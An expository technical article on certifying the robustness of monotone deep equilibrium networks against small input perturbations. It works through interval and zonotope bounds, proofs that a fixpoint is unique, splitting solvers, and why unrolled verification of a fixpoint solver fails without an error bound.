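# Verifying monotone deep equilibrium networks against input perturbations

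## Robustness certificates and networks defined by an equation

Robustness verification means trying to prove that no small change to a given input alters a trained neural network's answer. Most methods assume that the network is made of layers, each computing its output from that of the previous layer. In a deep equilibrium model (DEQ), the internal state is instead the solution of an equation that contains the input, and a numerical algorithm searches for that solution. Such an equation may have several solutions or none. In a monotone DEQ (monDEQ), a constraint on the weights guarantees exactly one solution for every input, so it makes sense to try to prove how the network's answer behaves over a whole region of inputs.

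### Attacks and certificates

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary images can still misclassify images that someone has deliberately altered slightly, even when a person cannot see the change (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*). Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation.

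A proof needs an exact meaning for "slightly", and the usual choice is a distance. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x contains every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ball is a box in which each coordinate may change by up to ε independently of the others. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ball is round. The choice of norm matters a great deal for images. A handwritten digit from MNIST, the standard small test set, has 784 pixels. At a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, all of them have changed by ε, so the corner is at an ℓ2 distance of √784 · ε = 28ε from x. Neither ball captures every change one might want to consider, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives image rotation as a simple example.

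Whether the prediction survives depends on one quantity, the score gap: the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. While the gap is positive the prediction is right. An attacker tries to make it negative somewhere in the ball, and the standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from some point in the ball, it repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ),

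where L is the loss, which grows as the network does worse on the correct class y, α is a step size, and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that any attacker relying on gradients can do, while conceding that isolated and much worse points might exist.

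An attack can fail even when the ball contains a misclassified input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with an image of an eight and a small convolutional network. At ε = 0.1, the network still classified the worst input found by 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball found an input that the network classifies as a two.

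A failed attack therefore suggests that a network is robust but does not prove it. A certificate is a proof that the score gap stays positive over the whole perturbation ball. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, Gowal and colleagues reached a verified error of 8.05%, which is a certified accuracy of 91.95%. They counted an image as a failure if their solvers ran out of time on it, so the true share of robust images may be higher.

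A verifier, the program that looks for certificates, is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it certifies every true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness is computationally hard. For networks with the common ReLU activation, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), the exact problem is NP-complete, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Incomplete verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the score gap. A positive bound gives a valid certificate, but a negative one is inconclusive because the bound may be loose.

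The scoring rules of the yearly competition for neural network verifiers reflect how much worse the field considers a wrong answer than no answer. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, received none for a timeout and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

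### Bounds through one layer

How a verifier gets its lower bound is easiest to see on a network small enough to check by hand. Take two inputs, one layer and two classes. The layer first computes

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the scores are s₁ = ReLU(a₁) and s₂ = ReLU(a₂). At the input (0.6, 0.4) the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network predicts class 1 with a score gap of 0.8. Suppose class 1 is correct, and the task is to certify the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25, in which x₁ runs from 0.35 to 0.85 and x₂ from 0.15 to 0.65.

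Interval bound propagation requires the least computation. It keeps one interval per coordinate. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, Gowal and colleagues map the vectors of centres μ and radii r to new centres Wμ + b and new radii |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value. Here both radii become 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so a₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5] and a₂ in [−0.3, 0.7]. ReLU is non-decreasing, so applying it to the ends of each interval gives [0.5, 1.5] for s₁ and [0, 0.7] for s₂. The lowest possible s₁ minus the highest possible s₂ is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which is negative, so the method gives no certificate.

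Yet the network is robust on this ball. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the gap is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.30. Where x₁ < x₂, the second score is zero and the gap is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.50. The true minimum is therefore 0.30. Interval bounds give a lower value because they bound each score separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x₁. They subtract the highest s₂, which requires x₁ = 0.85, from the lowest s₁, which requires x₁ = 0.35, although no single input can produce both.

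The loss compounds from layer to layer. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, calculate it for networks without activations, where the exact output radius is |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε and the layer-by-layer radius is |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε. The layer-by-layer radius can be larger because it takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling. For randomly initialised weights, the ratio of the exact radius to the layer-by-layer radius shrinks exponentially with depth. Including the interval bound in the training objective can undo much of this loss, which is how Gowal and colleagues got their results with such a crude method, but Mao and colleagues find that this tightening lowers ordinary accuracy.

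A zonotope keeps the shared dependence. It describes each coordinate as a centre plus multiples of common error terms, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. The ball becomes

x₁ = 0.6 + 0.25e₁, x₂ = 0.4 + 0.25e₂.

A linear layer acts on such expressions exactly, as *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) states in general form, and addition and subtraction give

a₁ = 1.0 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂, a₂ = 0.2 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂.

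The pairs (a₁, a₂) fill a tilted square with half the area of the box that the intervals describe. ReLU leaves a coordinate's expression unchanged if its range is entirely positive, as with a₁, and replaces it with zero if its range is entirely negative. The range of a₂, from −0.3 to 0.7, contains zero, where ReLU's slope changes, so no single linear expression describes ReLU exactly over that range.

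DeepZ, the zonotope verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced, handles this case by trapping the bent graph between two parallel lines. For a range [l, u] their slope is u/(u − l), here 0.7, and on the whole range 0.7a₂ ≤ ReLU(a₂) ≤ 0.7a₂ + 0.21. Taking the line halfway between them and covering the remaining uncertainty with a fresh error term e₃ gives

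s₂ = 0.7a₂ + 0.105 + 0.105e₃ = 0.245 + 0.175e₁ − 0.175e₂ + 0.105e₃.

Now the subtraction happens before anyone takes a worst case:

s₁ − s₂ = 0.755 + 0.075e₁ + 0.425e₂ − 0.105e₃.

The smallest value is 0.755 − 0.605 = 0.15, which is positive, so the network is certified. This bound is better but still only half the true minimum. It also requires one more error term for every neuron whose sign is undecided, so the description grows from layer to layer in a deep network.

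The exact value of 0.30 came from treating a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ < 0 as separate cases, in each of which the network is linear. Complete verifiers do this systematically, using a method called branch and bound. They bound the gap, and if the bound is not good enough, they split on the sign of a neuron and bound the gap again in each case. With n undecided neurons there may be 2ⁿ cases, which is why the worst case is exponential. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines this splitting with bound propagation that uses linear functions instead of intervals.

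All these methods visit each layer once per pass over the network. Layer k takes its input from layer k − 1 and not from any later layer. So if a set contains every value that layer k − 1 can produce, applying the rule for layer k once gives a set that contains every value layer k can produce. After the last layer, the set contains every possible vector of scores. A verifier may repeat the pass to tighten its bounds, but each pass has a fixed length, and the proof is by induction over a finite list of layers.

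### From a stack to an equation

To get from such a list of layers to a DEQ, begin with a network in which every layer has the same weights and every layer receives the input again:

zₖ₊₁ = f(x, zₖ), z₀ = 0.

A typical choice is f(x, z) = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), where W acts on the state and U on the input. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) show in *Deep Equilibrium Models* that a network that shares its weights across layers can reproduce any deep network of the same depth with a linear increase in layer width. They also observe that in some of these networks each layer changes the state less than the one before. For example, a single neuron with f(x, z) = ReLU(0.5z + x) and x = 1, starting from z = 0, has states 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

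At 2 another layer would change nothing, and one can find that number without any layers by solving z = 0.5z + 1. This is the step Bai and colleagues took. They dropped the stack and defined the network's state as a fixpoint, a state that f maps to itself:

z* = f(x, z*), y = Vz* + v.

The second equation is the readout, a linear map from the fixpoint to the class scores. Stacking one DEQ on another adds no expressive power in principle, since a single larger equation can express both.

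The forward pass searches for a root of f(x, z) − z and can use any root-finding algorithm. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, a relative of Newton's method that maintains an easily computed approximation to the inverse Jacobian (the inverse of the matrix of partial derivatives). They stopped it when the residual f(x, z) − z was small or when it reached a limit on the number of iterations. Being able to choose the algorithm is useful because a fixpoint can exist even when repeatedly applying f does not converge. For example, with f(x, z) = ReLU(−2z + x) and x = 1, repeated application starting from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, but Newton's method goes from 0 to the fixpoint z* = 1/3 in one step.

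Training needs the derivative of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights θ. In an ordinary network backpropagation gets it by working backwards through the layers, which requires the stored state of each. A DEQ can use implicit differentiation instead. Differentiating both sides of z* = f(x, z*) gives

dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ, and so dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to z at the fixpoint. The one-neuron example confirms it, with x in the role of θ: J is 0.5 and ∂f/∂x is 1, so the derivative is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which agrees with the explicit solution z* = 2x. Backpropagation through the stack would have added up 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … to arrive at the same number.

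In practice, the program solves the linear system (I − Jᵀ)u = (∂ℓ/∂z*)ᵀ for u, without forming the inverse, and multiplies the result by ∂f/∂θ. This calculation does not use the path the solver took to z*, so the program need not store it. According to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), backpropagation through K unrolled iterations takes memory proportional to K, while the implicit method takes an amount that does not depend on K. Bai and colleagues measured memory savings of up to 88% on large language-modelling tasks, with accuracy similar to or slightly better than that of the layered originals. However, Sato (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, describes DEQs as needing far more computation than conventional networks, because every input requires a new run of iterations.

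The mathematics behind deep equilibrium networks is older than their name. In 1987 Almeida and Pineda independently trained recurrent networks at their steady state by a method known as recurrent backpropagation. *Reviving and Improving Recurrent Back-Propagation* (2018) sets out the theorem behind this method, the implicit function theorem, which requires the fixpoint equation to be continuously differentiable and I − J to be invertible. Bai and colleagues used a fixpoint in place of depth in modern architectures, including transformers, at a larger scale than the earlier work had attempted.

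*Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests fixpoint models on image reconstruction, scientific computing, operations research and reasoning with language models. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) builds them into generative models. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) presents language models, closely related to looped transformers, that solve for a fixpoint before emitting each token. One with 770 million parameters outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text.

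The definition of a DEQ, however, does not ensure that a fixpoint exists. With a weight of 2, the equation in the one-neuron example becomes z = ReLU(2z + x). At x = 1 it has no solution, because z = 0 fails (ReLU(1) is 1) and z = 2z + 1 requires z = −1, which ReLU cannot produce. The iterates 0, 1, 3, 7 grow without limit, and a solver with an iteration cap passes its last state to the readout. At x = −1 there are two solutions, z = 0 and z = 1. If the score gap is z* − 0.5, they put the same input in opposite classes, and which one the solver finds depends on its starting point. A certificate for such an input would have to specify which fixpoint it covers. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, noted that the output of DEQs in general is "potentially ill-defined" and proposed the monotone constraint on W to fix this.

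## Why a monotone network has exactly one fixpoint

A single neuron shows what a constraint on the weights has to achieve. The equation z = ReLU(wz + x) has a solution wherever the graph of ReLU(wz + x) against z meets the diagonal. The graph has slope 0 on one side of a kink and slope w on the other. If w is below 1, both slopes are smaller than the diagonal's, so the graph crosses the diagonal exactly once, whatever x is. This includes negative weights of any size, even though repeatedly applying f can alternate forever when w = −2. If w is above 1, the graph may miss the diagonal or meet it twice, which is why a weight of 2 gave no solution at x = 1 and two solutions at x = −1.

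### Strong monotonicity

A network with many neurons needs a version of "w < 1" for matrices. For the equation z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is the activation function, Winston and Kolter require that I − W be strongly monotone. This means that for some m > 0,

dᵀ(I − W)d ≥ m‖d‖² for every vector d,

or equivalently dᵀWd ≤ (1 − m)‖d‖². Suppose the state moves by d. The signal that the neurons send one another then changes by Wd, and the condition limits how far Wd can point in the direction of d itself: always less than the length of d. Against d, or at right angles to it, Wd may have any size.

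The largest m that works, called the monotonicity margin, is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W, which is the average of I − W and its transpose. Only the symmetric part matters because the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to dᵀ(I − W)d. For one neuron the margin is 1 − w, which gives 0.5 for a weight of 0.5, 3 for a weight of −2, and −1 for the problematic weight of 2. The condition does not involve U, b or x, so checking W once covers every input.

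### The fixpoint as a zero of two operators

The proof that a positive margin leaves room for only one fixpoint comes from the theory of monotone operators, a branch of convex analysis. It begins with a different description of ReLU. Among all points with no negative coordinate, ReLU(a) is the one closest to a. In other words, ReLU is a proximal operator, a map of the form

prox(a) = argmin over z of ½‖a − z‖² + αf(z),

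where f is zero if z has no negative coordinate and infinite otherwise. The factor α > 0 makes no difference for this f, since multiplying zero or infinity by α changes neither.

At the minimum, a − z must belong to α∂f(z), where ∂f, the subdifferential, is the set of slopes of f at z. Setting α = 1 and a = Wz + Ux + b turns the fixpoint equation into

0 ∈ F(z) + G(z), with F(z) = (I − W)z − (Ux + b) and G = ∂f.

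For ReLU, the set G(z) can be described separately for each neuron. Its i-th component contains only 0 if zᵢ > 0, and every number less than or equal to 0 if zᵢ = 0. A fixpoint is therefore a state in which each neuron is either active, with zᵢ > 0 and F(z)ᵢ = 0, or inactive, with zᵢ = 0 and F(z)ᵢ ≥ 0.

Now suppose that z and z′ are both fixpoints for the same input, and let d = z − z′. There are then vectors g in G(z) and g′ in G(z′) with F(z) + g = 0 and F(z′) + g′ = 0. Subtracting the equations removes the input, and multiplying by dᵀ gives

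dᵀ(I − W)d = −dᵀ(g − g′) ≤ 0.

The inequality holds neuron by neuron. If zᵢ and zᵢ′ are both positive, gᵢ and gᵢ′ are both 0, and if both are zero, dᵢ is 0. If only zᵢ is positive, dᵢ is positive, gᵢ is 0 and gᵢ′ is at most 0, so dᵢ(gᵢ − gᵢ′) is not negative. But the left-hand side is at least m‖d‖², so d = 0 and the two fixpoints are the same.

The argument uses ReLU only in the inequality, which holds for the subdifferential of any convex function. According to Winston and Kolter, tanh, sigmoid and softplus also correspond closely to proximal operators of simple functions.

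### Weights that satisfy the constraint by construction

Training changes W at every step, and the condition has to survive each change. Winston and Kolter observe that many layers satisfy it when first initialised but that training normally moves W out of the permitted set. Their remedy is to train two other matrices, A and B, and compute W from them:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

Substituting this into the condition gives

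dᵀ(I − W)d = m‖d‖² + ‖Ad‖² − dᵀ(B − Bᵀ)d = m‖d‖² + ‖Ad‖².

The last term disappears because dᵀBd and dᵀBᵀd are equal. Since ‖Ad‖² cannot be negative, the margin is at least m for any A and B, so an ordinary optimiser can adjust them freely. The designer chooses m, and A can only raise the actual margin above it. This bound holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding can reduce a small margin.

The formula also covers every W that satisfies the condition. If W has a margin of at least m, then the symmetric part of I − W minus mI has no negative eigenvalue, so it can be factored as AᵀA. Setting B = W/2 gives the antisymmetric part. Many pairs A, B give the same W. Making A lower triangular and B strictly upper triangular could remove this redundancy, but Winston and Kolter found that general matrices worked about as well. The same construction covers convolutions. If A and B are convolutions with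 3 × 3 kernels, the product AᵀA gives W an effective kernel of 5 × 5.

### Two neurons by hand

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, use a monDEQ small enough to solve on paper:

z₁ = ReLU(−4z₁ − z₂ + x₁ + x₂),
z₂ = ReLU(z₁ − 4z₂ − x₁ + x₂),
y = z₁ − z₂.

In matrix form, W = [[−4, −1], [1, −4]], U = [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], b = 0, and the readout is (1, −1). The network predicts class 1 if y is positive and class 0 otherwise, so y is the score gap for an input that belongs to class 1. W comes from the formula with m = 4, A = I and B = [[1, 0], [1, 0]]. The symmetric part of I − W is 5I, so the actual margin is 5, which is the chosen m = 4 plus 1 from AᵀA.

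For the input x = (0.2, 0.5), Ux = (0.7, 0.3). Plain iteration from (0, 0) gives (0.7, 0.3) after one step. At the next step, the arguments of the two ReLUs are −2.4 and −0.2, so the state returns to (0, 0) and the cycle repeats forever.

To find the fixpoint directly, guess that both neurons are active. ReLU then changes nothing, and the fixpoint equation becomes the linear system (I − W)z = Ux:

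5z₁ + z₂ = 0.7 and −z₁ + 5z₂ = 0.3.

The solution is z* = (3.2/26, 2.2/26), or about (0.123, 0.085). Both coordinates are positive, so the guess was consistent and z* is a fixpoint of the network. The fixpoint is unique, so we don't need to try the other combinations of active and inactive neurons. The output is y = 1/26 ≈ 0.038, so the network predicts class 1.

The same reasoning gives the exact range of outputs over a perturbation ball. With both neurons active,

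z₁ = (6x₁ + 4x₂)/26, z₂ = (−4x₁ + 6x₂)/26, y = (10x₁ − 2x₂)/26.

In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05, x₁ runs from 0.15 to 0.25 and x₂ from 0.45 to 0.55. The smallest value of z₂ is 1.7/26, and z₁ is always larger than that, so both neurons stay active. The output ranges from 0.4/26 ≈ 0.0154 at (0.15, 0.55) to 1.6/26 ≈ 0.0615 at (0.25, 0.45). The network therefore assigns every input in the ball to class 1, and a good verifier should be able to prove this. For a general radius ε, the lowest output is (1 − 12ε)/26, so the prediction is safe up to ε = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

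Solving by guesswork does not scale. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, and real networks need an iterative solver.

### Forward-backward splitting

Operator splitting methods find a zero of F + G by handling F and G separately. The simplest of them, forward-backward splitting, moves a short distance against F and then applies the proximal operator of G. Starting from z = 0, it repeats

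z ← ReLU( z − αF(z) ) = ReLU( (1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b) )

until the relative change in z falls below a tolerance. With α = 1 this is plain iteration. A smaller α damps it by keeping part of the old state.

How small α must be follows from comparing what one step does to two states that differ by d. Before the ReLU, the squared distance between them becomes

‖d − α(I − W)d‖² ≤ (1 − 2αm + α²L²)‖d‖²,

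where L = ‖I − W‖₂ is the most that I − W can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances. The step therefore brings any two states closer together by a fixed factor whenever

0 < α < 2m/L².

By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a contraction such as the damped step has exactly one fixpoint, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. This point solves 0 ∈ F(z) + G(z), so it is also a fixpoint of the network. The network therefore has a fixpoint, which the argument above had not yet shown.

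In the two-neuron example, L² is 26 and m is 4, so the limit on the step size is 8/26, about 0.31. Müller and colleagues give the limit as 0.1538, which is 4/26, half of what their formula yields. Their choice of α = 0.1 is safe under either limit. It produces the states (0.07, 0.03), (0.102, 0.052) and (0.116, 0.066), and each step roughly halves the remaining distance to (0.123, 0.085).

Larger networks can require much smaller steps, because L appears squared in the step-size limit. For a monDEQ with 87 neurons trained on MNIST, Müller and colleagues give a guaranteed range that ends at α = 0.0125.

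### Peaceman-Rachford splitting

Peaceman-Rachford splitting avoids the limit on α by solving a linear system at each step instead of just multiplying by W. It keeps an auxiliary vector u beside z. Both start at zero, and with V = (I + α(I − W))⁻¹ each iteration computes

u½ = 2z − u,
z½ = V( u½ + α(Ux + b) ),
u ← 2z½ − u½,
z ← ReLU(u).

The first line reflects u through its projection ReLU(u), and the next two do the same with the linear operator F. A reflection of this kind never increases distances if the operator is monotone. If F has a positive margin, its reflection shrinks distances for every α > 0, so the combined iteration converges. Once it has converged, z½ equals z and u equals (1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b), so the last line is again the damped fixpoint equation. The final z therefore doesn't depend on α, although the final u does.

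For the two-neuron example, we can calculate exactly how fast both methods converge. The table gives the factor by which one iteration multiplies the distance to the solution while both neurons are active. For Peaceman-Rachford, this distance is measured in u.

| Step size α | Forward-backward | Peaceman-Rachford |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 1.08 (no convergence) | 0.36 |
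| 1 | 4.12 (cycles from zero) | 0.68 |

With α = 0.2, two Peaceman-Rachford iterations from zero already reach (0.124, 0.086).

Winston and Kolter saw the same pattern on a large network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Forward-backward splitting failed to converge for α above 0.125, while Peaceman-Rachford splitting at its best step size needed far fewer iterations. Its disadvantage is that it needs the inverse V, which takes on the order of n³ operations to compute for a dense matrix. However, the program has to compute V only once for given weights and can reuse it for every iteration and input. For convolutions, the fast Fourier transform breaks the inverse into many small ones, which in practice made an iteration two to three times slower than with ordinary convolutions. Growth in L still affects both methods. Winston and Kolter observed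 this growth during training, as Peaceman-Rachford splitting needed more and more iterations.

### What uniqueness strictly requires

A positive margin is sufficient for a unique fixpoint but not necessary. For ReLU networks the exact condition comes from optimisation theory. Write r for F(z). The description of active and inactive neurons then becomes

z ≥ 0, r = (I − W)z − (Ux + b) ≥ 0, zᵀr = 0,

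which is a linear complementarity problem: in each coordinate, z or r must be zero. Such a problem has exactly one solution for every possible vector Ux + b if and only if its matrix, here I − W, is a P-matrix, as *An output-sensitive algorithm for multi-parametric LCPs with sufficient matrices* (2008) states in its survey of matrix classes. A P-matrix is one whose principal minors are all positive. These are the determinants that remain after deleting any set of rows together with the columns of the same numbers. Nozari and Cortés (2018), in *Hierarchical Selective Recruitment in Linear-Threshold Brain Networks, Part I*, prove the corresponding theorem for the equation x = ReLU(Wx + d), which they study as a model of neurons in the brain.

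Equivalently, a matrix M is a P-matrix if, for every nonzero d, at least one of the products dᵢ(Md)ᵢ is positive. A positive margin is enough to guarantee this, because it makes the sum of these products, dᵀMd, positive, and a positive sum must have at least one positive term.

An ordinary feedforward network can have positive principal minors and exactly one fixpoint, yet violate the monotone constraint. Take two layers of one neuron each, z₁ = ReLU(c₁) and z₂ = ReLU(3z₁ + c₂). Written as a fixpoint equation, this network has I − W = [[1, 0], [−3, 1]]. All principal minors are 1, and there is only one solution, since one can compute z₁ and then z₂. But the margin is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the monotone constraint does not allow. A monotone network can still compute the same function if z₂ is replaced with z₂/3. This turns the weight of 3 into 1 and raises the margin to 0.5, and the readout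 can multiply by 3 to recover z₂. Revay and colleagues, whose work Sato summarises, relax the constraint on the weights by letting the network learn the norm in which distances must shrink.

The constraint is much weaker than requiring ‖W‖₂ < 1, the simplest way to ensure a unique fixpoint, under which plain iteration brings states closer together. Any W with ‖W‖₂ < 1 has a positive margin of at least 1 − ‖W‖₂. The two-neuron example has a margin of 5 even though its norm is √17, about 4.1.

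The exact condition is much harder to check than the margin. Nozari and Cortés point out that deciding whether a matrix is a P-matrix is co-NP-complete, and that a proof may require checking all of the roughly 2ⁿ principal minors. For 87 neurons, that is about 10²⁶ determinants. Checking the margin takes one eigenvalue computation, and the formula with A and B makes even that unnecessary.

The P-matrix condition is also useful in training. Implicit differentiation requires the inverse of I − DW, where D is the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes at the fixpoint, each between 0 and 1. A lemma in *On the unique solution of the generalized absolute value equation* (2020) implies that I − WD is invertible for every such D exactly when I − W is a P-matrix, and I − DW is invertible whenever I − WD is. So the same condition ensures that the inverse in the gradient formula always exists, even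 at the kink of a ReLU. Winston and Kolter prove directly that it exists for networks with a positive margin.

### What the constraint costs

The accuracies that Winston and Kolter reported in 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. On CIFAR-10, a monDEQ with one convolution and 172,000 parameters classified 74.0% of test images correctly. Neural ODEs, whose output solves a differential equation, were then the other implicit models with a guaranteed unique solution. The better of the two versions they tested reached 58.9% at the same size. A monDEQ with a million parameters, several image resolutions and augmented training data reached 89.0% after 16 hours of training on one graphics card. On MNIST, a fully connected monDEQ reached 98.1%.

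They also tried to train ordinary DEQs of the same form as their small multi-resolution network, with no constraint on W and with Broyden's method as the solver. These diverged within the first few epochs. The constraint alone did not prevent divergence, since networks with the monotone parameterization also diverged when Broyden's method was used to find their fixpoints, even with 300 iterations allowed. The constraint guarantees that a fixpoint exists, but finding it reliably took a solver whose convergence proof uses the constraint.

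The size of the margin seems to have little effect on accuracy, at least on easy data. Winston and Kolter set m = 1 throughout and found that values between 0.01 and 1 gave similar results. The MNIST network in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) has 87 neurons and m = 20, and Müller and colleagues report that it classifies 99 of the first 100 test images correctly.

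For harder data, the most informative recent results are for contraction, the stricter requirement that f itself bring states closer together. Sato redesigned a multiscale DEQ so that a few settings bound the Lipschitz constant of f, the most by which f can stretch a distance. A bound below 1 guarantees a unique fixpoint. On CIFAR-10, with 10 million parameters, the original network reached 93.23% accuracy. The redesigned one reached 93.73% with a bound of 14.43, which is too loose to guarantee a unique fixpoint, 91.44% with a bound of 1.0, at the edge of the guaranteed range, and 90.47% with a bound of 0.03. Since the redesigned network does as well as the original when the bound is loose, the loss of two to three points comes from tightening the bound, not the redesign. Training ran 3.3 times faster than the original at a bound of 1.0 and 4.75 times faster at 0.03. Monotonicity permits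 many networks that contraction forbids, so it may well reduce accuracy less, but Sato did not train a monotone version for comparison.

Other restrictions also guarantee a unique fixpoint. Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante (2024), in *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models*, require nonnegative weights and activations that are concave for nonnegative inputs, such as tanh or a ReLU capped at 6. Plain iteration then always converges. They report accuracy and parameter counts competitive with the 2020 monDEQ figures. Sittoni and Tudisco (2024), in *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models*, leave the weights unrestricted and restrict the activation instead. Roughly, multiplying its input by λ > 1 may multiply its output by at most λ^μ, for some μ below 1. Their theorem does not cover plain ReLU, for which μ is exactly 1. For DEQs with no such structure, *Certified Inference and Training for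 Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) still lists as basic theoretical questions whether a fixpoint exists and which one the solver finds if there are several.

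## Where layer-by-layer verification fails on a fixpoint solver

Müller and colleagues write the two kinds of network as programs and set them side by side. Slightly shortened, they look like this:

```
feedforward(x):              monDEQ(x):
    s = layer_1(x)               s = 0
    s = layer_2(s)               while not converged(s):
    ...                              s = g(x, s)
    s = layer_L(s)               return readout(s)
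    return s
```

Here g is one step of a solver such as forward-backward splitting. The program on the left runs each of its L lines once. The program on the right repeats a single line until the state stops changing. The number of passes depends on the weights and, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* notes, on how difficult the input is. Two inputs in the same perturbation ball may need different numbers of passes, so a verifier has no fixed list of steps to analyze.

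The loop arises because W in a monDEQ usually has nonzero entries on both sides of the diagonal. In the two-neuron example, z₁ depends on z₂ and z₂ on z₁, so neither can be computed first. *Implicit Deep Learning* (El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) shows that when an ordinary feedforward network is written as a fixpoint equation, its weight matrix is strictly triangular, so the equation can be solved by substitution, one layer at a time.

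### Unrolling the equation

The simplest way to remove the loop is to fix the number of passes at K. The result looks like a feedforward network, as *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) points out, and any verifier for feedforward networks can handle it.

On the two-neuron example, this leads to contradictory proofs for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 around (0.2, 0.5), starting from z = 0. After one application of f, the output is 2x₁, which is at least 0.3, so a verifier can prove that the whole ball belongs to class 1. After two, the first neuron is inactive everywhere in the ball and the output is −ReLU(4x₁ − 2x₂), which is never positive, so a verifier can prove that the whole ball belongs to class 0. The result is class 1 again after three applications and class 0 after four. At the centre, this alternation continues forever. At the corner (0.25, 0.45), the states repeat with a period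 of five, so the centre and the corner are in different classes after five applications.

Each proof is correct for the K-step network it analyses, but none applies to the monDEQ, whose output lies between 0.0154 and 0.0615 on this ball. Increasing K does not help because the iterates do not converge. El Ghaoui and colleagues prove that plain iteration converges if the largest eigenvalue of |W|, the matrix of absolute values of W's entries, is below 1, but in this example it is 5.

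### Unrolling a convergent solver

Forward-backward splitting with α = 0.1 does converge on this network, so one can unroll that instead. The proof is still about a truncated network, which can be robust where the monDEQ is not. If the ball's radius is increased to 0.15, the output after two solver steps, 0.3x₁ − 0.02x₂, is at least 0.002 throughout the ball, so a verifier would certify class 1. But the fixpoint for the corner (0.05, 0.65) has an output of −0.8/26, about −0.031, which is class 0.

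The repair is to bound the distance that the solver still had to cover when it stopped. Suppose one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most ρ < 1. The fixpoint z* stays where it is under a step, so after K steps

‖z_K − z*‖ ≤ ρᴷ‖z₀ − z*‖.

The right-hand side contains the unknown z*. The triangle inequality removes it:

‖z₀ − z*‖ ≤ ‖z₀ − z₁‖ + ‖z₁ − z*‖ ≤ ‖z₁ − z₀‖ + ρ‖z₀ − z*‖,

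and therefore ‖z₀ − z*‖ ≤ ‖z₁ − z₀‖/(1 − ρ). Together these give

‖z_K − z*‖ ≤ ρᴷ/(1 − ρ) · ‖z₁ − z₀‖.

After K iterations, the contraction factor and the length of the first step give an upper bound on the distance from z_K to the fixpoint z*. If the score gap is cᵀz plus a constant, the gap at z* can be lower than the gap at z_K by at most ‖c‖₂ times this bound. A verifier can therefore soundly certify the fixpoint by subtracting the largest such error over the input ball from its lower bound on the gap at z_K and checking that the result is positive.

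In the two-neuron example, ρ is √0.26, about 0.51, and ‖c‖₂ is √2. On the original ball of radius 0.05, the first step from zero is at most 0.0854 long, so the error term is about 0.247 · 0.51ᴷ. Both neurons stay active throughout, so the truncated network is linear on the ball and its lowest output is easy to calculate exactly.

| Steps K | Lowest output after K steps | Error term | Lower bound for the monDEQ |
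|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0300 | 0.1257 | −0.0957 |
| 2 | 0.0340 | 0.0641 | −0.0301 |
| 3 | 0.0302 | 0.0327 | −0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0254 | 0.0167 | 0.0087 |
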